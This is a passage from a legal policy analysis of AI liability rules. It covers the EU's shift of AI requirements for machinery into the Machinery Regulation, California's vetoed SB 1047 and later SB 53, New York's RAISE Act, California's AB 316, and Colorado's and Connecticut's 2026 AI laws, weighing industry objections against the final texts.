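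3. The Commission must add AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts, which are laws it adopts itself unless Parliament or the Council objects. They must reflect the AI Act's requirements on risk management, data, documentation, logging, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity, as well as quality management, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents.
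4. Until machinery has its own AI standards, a manufacturer that follows the AI Act's standards can presume that it meets the new machinery requirements.

The delegated acts must ensure protection "consistent with" the AI Act. Parliament's March version would have barred such rules from going beyond the AI Act, a limit that DIGITALEUROPE had welcomed. The final provision on machinery does not include that limit.

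| Rules | Start date in the 2024 act | Start date now |
| --- | --- | --- |
| High-risk uses in Annex III | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in products such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| High-risk AI in machinery | 2 August 2027, under the AI Act | By 2 August 2028, under the Machinery Regulation |

EUROGIP, a French body that works on occupational risks, notes in *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) that the Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027. It adds that the practical effect of the change will depend on the content of the delegated acts.

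### The injured worker before and after the change

Suppose the warehouse robot needs an outside check, so its software is high-risk. Its maker trained the recognition software almost entirely on pictures of people standing up. The robot hits a kneeling worker and breaks his leg. A court orders the maker to disclose its training records, and the worker's expert finds the gap. Article 10 of the AI Act requires a high-risk system's training data to represent the situations in which the system will work.

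Whether the gap breaks a mandatory rule depends on when the robot went on sale:

| Robot goes on sale | Rule broken under the 2024 act | Rule broken after the 2026 change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| June 2027 | No AI Act rule yet | No AI Act rule |
| December 2027 | Article 10 of the AI Act | No specific rule on training data |
| December 2028 | Article 10 of the AI Act | The new data requirement in the Machinery Regulation, if the Commission has carried it over |

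Where there is a specific rule, the worker has a strong case because the training records prove the breach. The court then presumes a defect and can presume causation too, and the maker has to prove that the robot was safe enough despite the breach.

The worker with a robot from December 2027 has a harder case after the change. He can argue that the robot breaks the Machinery Regulation's general requirement that control systems must not create hazardous situations. But proving that more or less means proving that the robot was unsafe, so the presumption helps him little. He might still find a more specific breach. For example, the Machinery Regulation requires self-evolving control systems to record data on their safety decisions, and a robot without that function would break the rule. Otherwise he can rely on the presumption for cases where proof is excessively difficult, which requires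 him to show that a defect is likely.

A claimant cannot get the presumption by showing that the maker ignored an AI standard, because standards are voluntary. A court could still treat the standard as evidence of how safe a robot should be. The lawyers Ahmadi and Haas (2026) advise machine makers to avoid liability by following the current state of science and technology in their risk assessments until the new standards arrive.

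The gap in December 2027 comes from the postponement, not from the move to Section B. A patient injured by an AI-guided medical device sold that month would have the same problem, although medical devices are still in Section A. The move matters from August 2028, when the worker's case will depend on how fully the Commission has copied the AI Act's requirements, and whether it has done so on time.

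### The unions' objections

Trade unions opposed the exemption from the start. The German trade union confederation, DGB, wrote to the labour minister in March that the exemption would strip protection from people who work alongside machines. On 6 May, the day before the deal, industriAll Europe wrote to Arba Kokalari, one of Parliament's negotiators. In *Urgent concerns regarding the Digital AI Omnibus* (2026), industriAll Europe asked whether the law would contain a binding guarantee against weaker protection, whether the Commission had assessed the effects on worker safety, and what evidence showed that the existing rules were a disproportionate burden on machine makers.

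The requirement of "consistent" protection is a partial guarantee, but the Commission decides which requirements are "relevant" to machinery. The final law gives very little evidence that the two regulations overlap. Its recital on machinery states only that applying both "might lead to overlaps". Another recital states that the AI Act complements the product laws in Annex I "without duplicating them", as the unions had argued and contrary to the associations' case.

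*Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers* (Ståhl and Romani, 2026), written for the European Trade Union Confederation in August, describes a forklift whose AI fails to recognise a colleague, so the emergency brake never engages and no record shows why. The paper warns that machinery will be in limbo until 2028 because the AI Act's duties "no longer apply". This is partly wrong, because those duties had never applied to machinery and would have started in August 2027 at the earliest. The paper is right that standards cannot fill the gap and that nobody yet knows how completely the Commission will transfer the rules.

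The unions also feared a narrower definition of "safety component", because an AI system outside the definition is usually not high-risk and so is subject to fewer rules. The new definition excludes AI used solely for convenience, efficiency or other purposes unrelated to safety. But a system still counts if its failure would endanger people, so the forklift's brake remains covered. VDMA had also asked lawmakers to exclude components that a machine needs to function, but they did not adopt this limit. It might have excluded software that both steers a robot and stops it from hitting people.

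In their public objections, the unions said little about the duties of deployers and suppliers, where the change may hurt workers most. Article 25 of the AI Act, on cooperation between suppliers and providers, and Article 26, on the duties of deployers, no longer apply directly to machinery, and neither is on the list of provisions that the Commission must carry over. Unless the Commission adds similar duties or other law imposes them, an employer with a high-risk robot will not have to appoint someone to oversee it, keep its logs or tell workers about it. General workplace safety law still applies. The robot maker also loses its right under the AI Act to a written agreement with its software supplier, and will have to negotiate for the information it needs to defend itself, or to recover its money, after an accident.

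## California's SB 1047

SB 1047 was a California bill that would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to guard against attacks and accidents that kill many people or cause at least $500 million of damage. It would not have addressed smaller accidents, such as one that breaks a warehouse worker's leg. State senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced it on 7 February 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

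The associations still attacked SB 1047 as a liability law, arguing that developers would have to pay for what other people did with their models. The California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber) led a coalition that wrote to legislators in March, May and August and to Newsom in September. Eight associations signed the first letter and fourteen signed the last. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024) lists twelve versions of the bill, so an objection that was fair in March could be out of date by September.

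### What the final bill required

The version that reached Newsom, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered a model if its training used more than 10^26 computing operations and cost over $100 million. It also covered models made by fine-tuning a covered model (training it further on new data) with at least 3 × 10^25 operations costing over $10 million. From 2027 a state agency could change the computing thresholds but not the dollar amounts. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) estimated in June that the most advanced models had used about a tenth of the 10^26 threshold.

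The bill defined "critical harm" as one of the following:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- mass casualties or $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure;
- the same level of harm from a model that acts with little human oversight and does something that would be a crime for a person;
- other harms of comparable gravity.

Harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere did not count.

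Under the bill, a developer had to secure a covered model against theft and misuse before training it, be able to shut it down, and publish a safety protocol with sensitive parts removed. Before release, the developer had to test whether the model could cause critical harm and take reasonable care to prevent such harm. It could not release a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm. Developers had to have an outside auditor check their compliance every year from 2026, and had 72 hours to report safety incidents. Companies that rented out enough computing power to train such a model had to identify their customers.

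Only the Attorney General could sue over these duties, so victims had no private right of action. The state could ask for an injunction, damages and punitive damages. It could also ask for a penalty if a violation had caused harm or threatened public safety. The first penalty could reach 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, and later penalties could reach 30%. For the cheapest covered model, that meant $10 million and then $30 million. Damages had no cap. The June version mentioned damages for "persons aggrieved", but the final version did not specify who would receive them.

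Victims could still have sued under ordinary negligence law, and might have used a breach of the bill as evidence of carelessness. The bill would also have voided any contract term that shifted the developer's liability under the bill to a customer in return for access to the model. In Brussels, BSA, ITI and others had asked for the freedom to allocate responsibilities by contract.

### How the standard of care changed

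| Version | What the developer had to show | Copies modified by others |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 March | It can "reasonably exclude the possibility" that the model has, or comes close to having, a hazardous capability | Count even if the capability appears only after outside experts modify the model |
| June | "Reasonable assurance" that the model poses no unreasonable risk of critical harm | Original developer responsible up to 3 × 10^25 operations of fine-tuning |
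| Final | "Reasonable care" to avoid an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Similar, but the fine-tuning must also cost over $10 million before responsibility shifts |

Under the March version, a developer had to decide before training whether it could make a "positive safety determination", and certify the result under penalty of perjury. The coalition called this a "catch-22", because nobody can test a model before it exists. The Senate Judiciary Committee (2024) replied that developers only had to find out whether they could make the determination. It expected that most could not, and that they would adopt safeguards and train the model anyway.

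By June the determination had become an optional "limited duty exemption". The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection agreed with the coalition that the exemption put developers in an impossible position. But the committee responded by removing it, which made the bill stricter because every covered model was now subject to the full duties.

Some letters criticised wording that had already been amended. On 6 August the National Venture Capital Association objected to the requirement to "reasonably exclude the possibility" of a hazardous capability (NVCA, 2024). Lawmakers had replaced that phrase with "provide reasonable assurance", as a marked-up text on LegiPlex shows, and the June amendments had removed the term "hazardous capability". The June text also stated that reasonable assurance did not mean full certainty. The association was right that a false certification could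 still lead to prison, because the perjury clause remained in the bill until August.

Wiener's August amendments removed that clause, abolished a planned regulator called the Frontier Model Division and introduced a reasonable care standard, according to Campus Technology's *California AI Regulation Bill Advances to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments* (2024). The *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* describes reasonable care as the most common standard in existing tort law. The consumer group Consumer Watchdog reported that several of the changes, including looser liability, came from the AI developer Anthropic. The coalition had also complained about perjury and the new regulator since March, so both Anthropic and the coalition could have had some influence.

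Consumer Watchdog also wrote, incorrectly, that the state could now sue only for an injunction, and only after a disaster. The final text allows damages and penalties as well, and it requires actual harm or imminent danger only for penalties.

### Liability for other people's misuse

In a letter to the Senate Judiciary Committee on 11 March about the original bill, Chamber of Progress (2024) objected to "third-party, after-the-fact liability" and quoted the clause on capabilities that appear only after outside experts modify a model. The clause did require developers to account for such modifications when they assessed a model. Chamber of Progress also complained that the bill was too lenient on companies building on existing models, which it thought would entrench the largest developers. Both complaints arose because the bill placed most duties on whoever trained the original model. Relieving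 that developer would have meant either shifting its duties to the companies building on its model or removing them altogether.

In its final letter, dated 6 September (CalChamber 2024), the coalition asked for a veto because the bill imposed "untenable liability risks regardless of culpability". It compared developers to engine makers who must guarantee that nobody will ever build a dangerous car with their engine, and who are "automatically liable" if someone does. It had used the same comparison two weeks earlier in CalChamber's *Floor Alert*, sent to legislators after the August amendments.

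By then the comparison was wrong on both points. The bill required developers to take reasonable care, so it did not make them liable regardless of fault, and the state had to prove a violation before it could recover anything. A court would consider the quality of the developer's safety protocol, whether the developer had followed it, how the protocol compared with competitors' protocols, and how rigorously the developer had investigated the risks. The coalition acknowledged this standard in its letter when it complained that "reasonable care" was too vague.

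The coalition imagined someone fine-tuning a model on data about biological weapons that the original developer had deliberately left out. If the fine-tuning passed both thresholds, that person would become a developer with the full set of duties. Otherwise, the original developer could be liable, but the state would have to show something like a failure to test how easily the model picked up dangerous knowledge. A developer that had done those tests as carefully as its competitors would have a good defence.

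But part of the complaint remained unresolved. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection doubted that developers could vouch for a model after so much fine-tuning by others. Citing leaked and possibly unreliable figures, it noted that OpenAI's GPT-4 had trained on about 13 trillion tokens (fragments of text), while a model's behaviour could start to change after fine-tuning on about 200,000. The committee let the regulator adjust the threshold from 2027 but did not solve the problem. The final definition of a modified copy was also badly drafted. On one reading, it left out copies fine-tuned for less than $10 million, the ones the associations worried about most. Lawmakers probably did not intend this.

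The coalition had a stronger case against the ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk, because the ban did not mention care. A developer might run every sensible test, find nothing and release the model, and a month later someone might discover an easy way to get weapon designs out of it. The state could then argue that the risk existed on the day of release, whatever the developer knew. A court might have ruled that a risk nobody could have foreseen was not unreasonable, but the text left this open. The coalition's letters after August do not raise this objection.

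Developers already owed people ordinary care under California's Civil Code, as the Senate Judiciary Committee pointed out. So the final bill added less to their liability than the letters suggested. It mainly added specific safety duties and gave a public official the power to enforce them.

### The other objections

The Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA), which had signed the coalition's letters in March and May, wrote to Newsom separately on 30 August with the Consumer Technology Association. They argued that the bill relied on standards that did not exist for measuring how likely a model was to fail or be misused. This was a fair description of the science. In April the Senate committee had called the bill's requirement to follow all relevant guidance "arguably overly vague". The final bill only required developers to consider such guidance, and it let courts compare developers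 with their competitors. That comparison would not have helped a company that was first to build a more capable kind of model, and it would have been too lenient if the whole industry was careless.

The Senate Judiciary Committee pointed out that seven leading companies had already promised the White House in 2023 to test their models before release, partly with outside experts. A company can sincerely make that promise and still not want to be sued over how well it kept it. The coalition told Newsom that it would support a bill in 2025 that might build on standards the US AI Safety Institute had just released, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that there were no standards.

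The objection about open-source models, which anyone can download and modify, held up better. In March the coalition feared that developers would have to be able to shut down every copy. The June amendments limited the shutdown duty to models that the developer controlled. But the developer still had to take reasonable care over copies it no longer controlled, whose users could remove the safeguards. By contrast, a company that keeps its model on its own servers can cut off a dangerous user. On 22 August, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) wrote that open-source developers might find it impossible to comply and that small businesses would lose access to their models. The bill imposed no duties on those small businesses, but they would still have lost access if the large developers had stopped releasing models.

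All the associations wanted lawmakers to regulate harmful uses of AI rather than the technology. The coalition argued that a model's size was a poor guide to its danger, so the bill would burden safe large models and miss dangerous small ones. Wiener replied that a model's average performance rises predictably with the computing power used to train it. Both can be right, since a small model trained for one dangerous purpose may be more dangerous than a large general one. The coalition was less convincing when it claimed that "critical harms" included automated phishing campaigns, because a campaign would have had to cause mass casualties or about $500 million of damage to count.

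The associations also argued that AI safety was a federal matter. They pointed to draft federal guidance and to President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests. Neither made developers liable for harm, and the guidance was voluntary. The coalition urged Newsom not to let the "unknown outcomes of upcoming elections" rush California. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025.

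| Objection | Final bill | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Perjury for false certifications | Civil penalties only | Won |
| Safety determination before training | Removed, with full duties for all covered models | Won, at a cost |
| New regulator | Division removed, but a nine-member board remained | Partly won |
| Shutdown of copies outside the developer's control | Limited to models the developer controls | Won |
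| Liability for misuse by others | Reasonable care, but modified copies still count | Partly won |
| Thresholds based on size and cost | Kept | Lost |
| Identity checks on computing customers | Kept | Lost |

### Supporters and independent critics

Three advocacy groups sponsored the bill: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action. Its other supporters included small AI companies and a council of ironworkers' unions. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called the bill "the bare minimum that Californians should expect" from the industry. It argued that the duties applied only to models costing over $100 million, matched national and international guidelines, and largely repeated what developers said they already did. If so, compliance would have cost careful companies little, although they would still have faced a greater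 risk of lawsuits.

Chamber of Progress had dismissed the dangers as nightmare scenarios with "no basis in reality". In response, the Senate Judiciary Committee cited a 2023 statement, signed by the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, that called for reducing the risk of human extinction from AI. The committee also quoted two pioneers of the methods behind modern AI: Geoffrey Hinton, who called the bill "a very sensible approach", and Yoshua Bengio, who called it practical. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, supported the bill but wanted it stricter, with mandatory outside audits and no $500 million threshold. Lawmakers added the audits but kept the threshold.

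ITPro Today's *California AI Bill Passes State Assembly, Pushing AI Fight to Newsom* describes a rift between researchers who feared that AI could help people build weapons or carry out cyberattacks and others who thought the technology was nowhere near capable of either. They disagreed about how soon the danger would arrive, and this disagreement did not depend on their views of liability.

The bill also divided California's Democrats. Nancy Pelosi, a former Speaker of the US House of Representatives, called it "well-intentioned but ill-informed", and the coalition quoted her to Newsom. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce cited similar doubts from representatives Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna about the bill's scope. All three represented districts in or near Silicon Valley, so they had local employers to consider.

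The state Senate passed an early version of the bill by 32 votes to 1. It passed the final version by 29 to 9, according to *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*, published by Senator Scott Wiener's office. Opposition grew even though amendments had mostly softened the bill, which suggests that the campaign against it had some effect. The Assembly vote was 48 to 16, according to FastDemocracy (2024).

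### The veto

Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, gave reasons that overlap with only part of what the associations had argued:

| Newsom's position | The associations' position |
| --- | --- |
| Small, specialised models may be as dangerous as large ones | Same, in the coalition's letters from March onwards |
| The bill ignores whether a system is used in high-risk settings | Similar, from the coalition, Chamber of Progress and NVCA |
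| The bill could curtail innovation | Same, from all of them |
| Rules need evidence, and federal guidance is still in progress | Similar, from the coalition, SIIA and the US Chamber |
| California may need to act alone | Opposite: leave it to the federal government |
| There is a real problem to solve | Chamber of Progress called the threats imaginary, but the others accepted the need for safety rules |

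Newsom did not mention liability, misuse by third parties or open-source developers, although the coalition had listed the liability argument first among its unresolved concerns. He may have found the argument persuasive and left it out, or accepted that the August amendments had dealt with it. He called for severe consequences for "bad actors", the coalition's term for the people it wanted to hold responsible, but he did not use the term to argue that developers should be spared.

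Governor Newsom's clearest reason for the veto was also the coalition's most consistent objection. He warned that a law limited to the largest models could give the public a "false sense of security". That argument supports covering more models, whereas the associations wanted fewer rules for developers. His second reason, that the bill did not consider whether a model was used in high-risk settings, also supports a broader law. A law based on high-risk uses would apply to employers, banks and hospitals as well as a few AI developers, and CalChamber represents many such employers.

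Newsom also exaggerated when he wrote that the bill applied stringent standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system. The duties applied to the model as a whole and concerned only critical harm. The blogger thezvi, in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, replied that the required safeguards mostly meant having a safety policy, disclosing it and following it. This slightly understated the requirements, since the bill also banned some releases and required audits.

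The overlap between the message and the letters does not show that the associations persuaded Newsom. Earlier in 2024, he had warned at a symposium in Berkeley that California could put itself in a "perilous position" by over-regulating AI or chasing "a shiny object". The coalition quoted these remarks to him in September, so it knew he was already inclined to agree. He had also heard from members of Congress in his own party. He had signed more than a dozen AI bills in the previous 30 days, so he did not oppose all AI regulation.

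The bill's sponsors, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, called the veto a setback for responsible AI development around the world in *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024). In its statement on the veto, CalChamber thanked Newsom and offered to work with him and the Legislature on "the safety and transparency of frontier AI models". It asked that any new rules follow national standards and that the state enforce existing laws against harmful uses of AI. In 2025 California adopted SB 53, a narrower law on frontier models.

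## State AI laws after SB 1047

After Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, state legislators kept writing AI bills, and most of those that passed required less of developers than SB 1047 would have. California and New York adopted disclosure laws for frontier developers, the companies that train the most powerful models. California also barred defendants from blaming an AI system's autonomy for harm. Colorado replaced a law on AI decisions with a narrower one before the original ever applied. Connecticut's governor signed a wide-ranging AI act against the advice of trade associations.

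### Frontier developers in California and New York

After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom asked a group of experts how California should regulate frontier models. Their June 2025 report recommended transparency and incident reporting. Scott Wiener, who had written SB 1047, based a new bill, SB 53, on the report, and Newsom signed it in September 2025.

SB 53 applies to companies that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, the same threshold as SB 1047. Most of its duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. Developers must also report serious safety incidents to the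 state within 15 days, and alert an authority such as the police within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger.

Unlike SB 1047, SB 53 neither requires reasonable care nor bans the release of risky models. A developer must explain whether and how it manages the risks, but the law does not set a required level of safety. A company can comply by publishing a modest framework and following it. Because it can be penalized for promising more and falling short, it has some reason to promise little.

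People injured by a model cannot sue under SB 53. Only the Attorney General can collect the law's penalties, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation* (2025). The law gives a private right of action only to whistleblowers who suffer retaliation, as Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* explains. An injured person could still bring an ordinary negligence claim, and might use the developer's published framework as evidence of what the developer had considered necessary.

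The penalties fell sharply between versions in both states:

| Bill version | Maximum penalty per violation | Ban on releasing models with an unreasonable risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | 10% of the cost of training computation, then 30% | Yes |
| SB 53, earlier in 2025 | $10 million | No |
| SB 53, as signed | $1 million | No |
| RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025 | $10 million, then $30 million | Yes |
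| RAISE Act, as amended in March 2026 | $1 million, then $3 million | No |

California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) states that legislators narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns". They cut the penalty, dropped the independent audits planned from 2030, and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. They also removed the Attorney General's power to update the definition of a covered developer, excused false statements made reasonably and in good faith, and excluded contractors from the whistleblower protections. This is unusually direct evidence that opposition changed a bill's text, although the committee did not identify who had asked for each change. Wiener hardly needed the concessions to win votes, since the Senate had already passed an earlier version 37 to 0, but he did need Newsom's signature, which he had failed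 to get the year before.

Even after these changes, the committee listed Chamber of Progress, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Consumer Technology Association as opponents. CalChamber, CCIA and TechNet opposed the bill unless legislators amended it further. The committee warned that some groups might not have had time to update their positions because the latest amendments had appeared only the week before.

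CalChamber, CCIA and TechNet welcomed the amendments in a joint letter but asked for at least 60 days to correct a violation before any penalty. They did not get this correction period. They also objected to "a $1 million fine for a possible paperwork error". That misdescribes the penalty, which depends on the seriousness of the violation and cannot exceed $1 million. It applies only to companies with annual revenue over $500 million, so the maximum is less than 0.2% of their revenue.

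The three associations also argued that the bill should cover powerful models regardless of company size, and cited the Chinese developer DeepSeek as a small company with an influential model. Newsom's experts had made the same criticism of thresholds based on company size. But legislators had just raised the revenue threshold in response to opposition, and the associations' proposal would have brought more companies under the law. Large developers, some of which belong to these associations, would benefit if their smaller rivals had the same duties.

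The associations also repeated their complaint about modified models, asking for a clear statement that a developer's obligations end when an unrelated company substantially modifies its model. This issue mattered less than under SB 1047 because SB 53 penalises a developer for failing to disclose, report or follow its framework, rather than for harm done by a modified copy.

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. According to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, that version banned large developers from deploying a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion of damage. SB 1047 had contained a similar ban.

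Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 on condition that legislators amend it. The amended version, which she signed on 27 March 2026, closely tracks California's SB 53, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* describes lower penalties and a revenue test identical to California's. New York kept a shorter, 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and set up an office in its financial regulator to oversee developers. It did not create a private right of action.

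New York's decision to copy California eased one of industry's standing complaints, that state laws conflict. Hochul may have been responding to that complaint, or she may not have wanted New York to be much stricter than the state where most of the developers are based.

### AB 316 and the autonomy defence

California's AB 316 concerns ordinary lawsuits rather than public enforcement. Since 1 January 2026, a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system may not argue in its defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Defendants can still dispute causation, argue that the harm was unforeseeable, or show that someone else was partly at fault.

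Suppose the worker with the broken leg sues the robot's maker in California. Under AB 316, the maker cannot argue in its defense that the robot swung into the aisle on its own. It can still argue that the integrator's settings caused the collision, or that it tested the software with reasonable care. The worker still has to prove carelessness or a defect, and the law gives the worker no new access to the robot's software or logs.

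AB 316 probably became law a year after the veto of SB 1047 partly because its effect was limited. It created no regulator, penalty or safety duty, and it left the burden of proof unchanged. It is also hard for industry to oppose in principle, because EUnited had argued in 2017 that the people and companies behind robots could be held accountable for them, and AB 316 is based on the same idea.

Colorado and Connecticut included similar clauses in their 2026 laws, and NetChoice, a trade association of online businesses, objected to Connecticut's. Under that clause, the use of an AI tool "shall not be a defense" to a claim of employment discrimination. NetChoice (2026) accepted that the aim might be to stop employers from blaming their software suppliers. But it feared that claimants' lawyers would read the clause to mean that an employer could not use a tested and audited tool as evidence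 that it had not meant to discriminate. NetChoice argued that employers would then go back to human screening, which it said has its own record of unequal results.

This is a reasonable worry about drafting, but the quoted words only stop an employer from winning just because software made the choice. A court could still hear evidence about how the employer had tested the software. California's law avoids much of the doubt by listing the arguments a defendant can still make. NetChoice's letter asked Connecticut's governor to veto the whole bill and did not propose a similar list.

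### Colorado's duty of care

Governor Jared Polis signed Colorado's SB 24-205 in May 2024. It covered "high-risk" AI systems, which make or are a substantial factor in important decisions about people, such as who gets a job or a loan. Developers and deployers had to take reasonable care to protect people from discrimination by these systems. Courts would presume that a company had taken reasonable care if it met the law's procedural duties, which made those duties a mild safe harbour. Only the Attorney General could enforce the law.

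Colorado Governor Jared Polis signed the state's AI law with reservations and asked legislators to revisit it before it was due to take effect in February 2026, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado Rewrites Its Landmark AI Law* (2026). Legislators could not agree on a revision in the regular session of 2025, and in a special session that August they agreed only to postpone the law to 30 June 2026. Many technology companies had warned that the law would drive businesses away from Colorado, according to Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation*. A working group that included legislators and the offices of the governor and the Attorney General then negotiated a replacement, which Polis signed on 14 May 2026.

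| | SB 24-205 (2024) | SB 26-189 (2026) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Duty of care against discrimination | Yes | Removed |
| Risk management programmes and impact assessments | Required | Removed |
| Explanation after an unfavourable decision | Required | Required within 30 days |
| Enforcement | Attorney General | Attorney General, usually after 60 days to correct the violation |
| Division of liability between developer and deployer | No rule | According to relative fault |
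| Start date | 1 February 2026, then 30 June 2026 | 1 January 2027 |

*Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*, by the privacy advocacy group EPIC, counts the duty of care among the important protections that the legislature removed. The new act, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), instead relies on giving people information. Deployers must tell people that they use automated tools in decisions about them. People who receive an unfavourable decision can correct wrong data and ask for human review, though only "to the extent commercially reasonable".

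The act also covers liability when someone sues over a decision under Colorado's existing anti-discrimination laws. Suppose an employer uses a tool to rank job applicants, and a court awards a rejected applicant $100,000. If the court finds the tool's developer 60% at fault and the employer 40%, the developer owes $60,000 and the employer $40,000. Neither company is liable for the whole sum unless existing law already allows it, so if the developer is bankrupt, the applicant may never receive the $60,000. Under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, by contrast, an injured person can claim full compensation from any of the companies liable for the same damage.

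A developer is liable under this section only if the employer used the tool in a way the developer intended, documented, marketed or agreed to. If an employer buys software for planning shifts and uses it to reject applicants, the developer is not liable. This rule is close to what the associations had demanded over SB 1047.

Colorado's act went against industry's wishes by voiding any contract term that makes one company cover liability for another's discriminatory conduct. An employer with little bargaining power therefore cannot be required by contract to pay for the developer's discrimination. The act makes an exception for a developer whose customer used the tool in an unintended way, if the developer gave its customers the information the act requires. Both sides can still buy insurance.

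Law firms disagree about how much of this is new. Shook, Hardy & Bacon wrote in *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* that the old law's rule was joint and several liability, under which each company can owe the full amount. Holland & Knight (2026) found no liability framework in the old law. Holland & Knight's account fits better with the old law, which only the Attorney General could enforce.

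Whether companies benefited depends on their business. Developers no longer have a duty of care and are protected against claims over unintended uses. But the law now covers more banks and health-care organisations, according to Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026). Goodwin also expects the liability rules to encourage the risk management that the act no longer requires, because a company that cannot pass on the cost of its own discrimination has a reason to look for it. Companies also lost the presumption that the old law offered, because complying with the act is not a defence to a discrimination claim.

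Colorado General Assembly's *SB26-189* (2026) shows that the bill as introduced already allocated fault between developers and deployers and ruled out a new private right of action. Any bargaining over those choices must therefore have taken place before the bill was public, so it is hard to tell what the associations contributed. Polis's reservations, voiced two years earlier, would have been enough to keep pressure on legislators. The act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, although Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warned that a lawsuit by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, could delay it.

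### Connecticut's SB 5

In 2025 the Connecticut Senate passed an AI bill, but Governor Ned Lamont, who feared it would hamper innovation, helped stop it by threatening a veto. The bill's supporters tried again in 2026 with SB 5, which has narrower rules instead of a single framework for high-risk AI. The rules cover AI companions (chatbots that maintain a relationship with the user), hiring tools, AI-generated content, social media feeds and whistleblowers at frontier developers.

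CCIA (2026) opposed the bill in a letter for the committee hearing on 4 March. It argued that consumer protection, civil rights, privacy and product liability law already applied to AI, and that legislators should fill only "clearly defined gaps" and not "layer expansive new liability regimes on AI developers". Much of the letter concerned vague definitions, and the final text, the Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026), deals with some of these complaints:

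| CCIA's objection in March | Final act | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The definition of a companion could include customer service and productivity tools | Excludes both, unless companies market them as companions | Won |
| Hourly reminders that the user is talking to an AI would annoy people | Hourly for minors, every three hours for adults, or a notice that stays visible | Partly won |
| Duties to detect signs of self-harm are vague and would require intrusive monitoring | Apply to statements "clearly indicating a risk" | Partly won |
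| "Specific and substantial danger" has no definition | Still has none | Lost |

Like CCIA, the Connecticut Business & Industry Association (CBIA) asked for changes. In *Sweeping AI, Online Safety Bill Impacts All Industries* (2026), it reported that it had worked throughout the process to "narrow, clarify, or limit" provisions and still had concerns about several of them. The legislature passed the bill on 1 May, and five days later NetChoice asked Lamont for a veto.

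NetChoice's best evidence that SB 5 duplicated existing law was a February memorandum from Connecticut's Attorney General, which explained that the state's ban on unfair trade practices already covers companies that use AI to deceive consumers. But the examples NetChoice took from it concern misleading claims, fake reviews and deepfakes. They do not show that existing law required a companion app to respond properly when a user talks about suicide, which SB 5 requires.

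NetChoice also cited Colorado's "algorithmic discrimination" framework as one of the conflicting laws that companies would have to follow, but Polis signed the framework's repeal eight days after the letter. State laws on frontier models were also becoming more alike. Connecticut uses the same computing threshold as California and the same $500 million revenue test as California and New York. The complaint about conflicting laws is stronger for hiring tools, where Colorado and Connecticut require different notices and their rules take effect on different dates.

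Connecticut's act imposes milder liability than the associations' letters might suggest. The Attorney General alone enforces most of its provisions, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), and the sections on AI companions expressly rule out a private right of action. A frontier developer that breaks the whistleblower rules faces a penalty of at most $1,000 per violation, compared with a maximum of $1 million in California. The hiring rules require disclosure but no risk assessments, and they do not mention algorithmic discrimination (Marmor, Serafino and Sisto, 2026). An applicant who suffers discrimination can still sue under the state's older employment law, where the clause on defences applies.

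Lamont signed the bill in late May, and his office called it bipartisan in *Governor Lamont Signs Legislation Establishing Youth Online Safety Protections* (2026). The title puts young people's safety before AI, which may help explain his change of mind. A ban on harmful companion apps for minors is harder to veto than a general framework for high-risk systems. The new bill also contained training and research programmes that NetChoice supported. The associations had mostly repeated arguments that had worked on Lamont in 2025, but this bill was much narrower.

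### Bills that would limit liability

Some legislators have proposed protecting developers from lawsuits. California's SB 813, introduced in 2025, proposed that private bodies approved by the Attorney General certify AI developers. Under the original bill, certification would have given a developer a defence against claims for injury or property damage. Illinois's SB 3444 also proposed to limit developers' liability.

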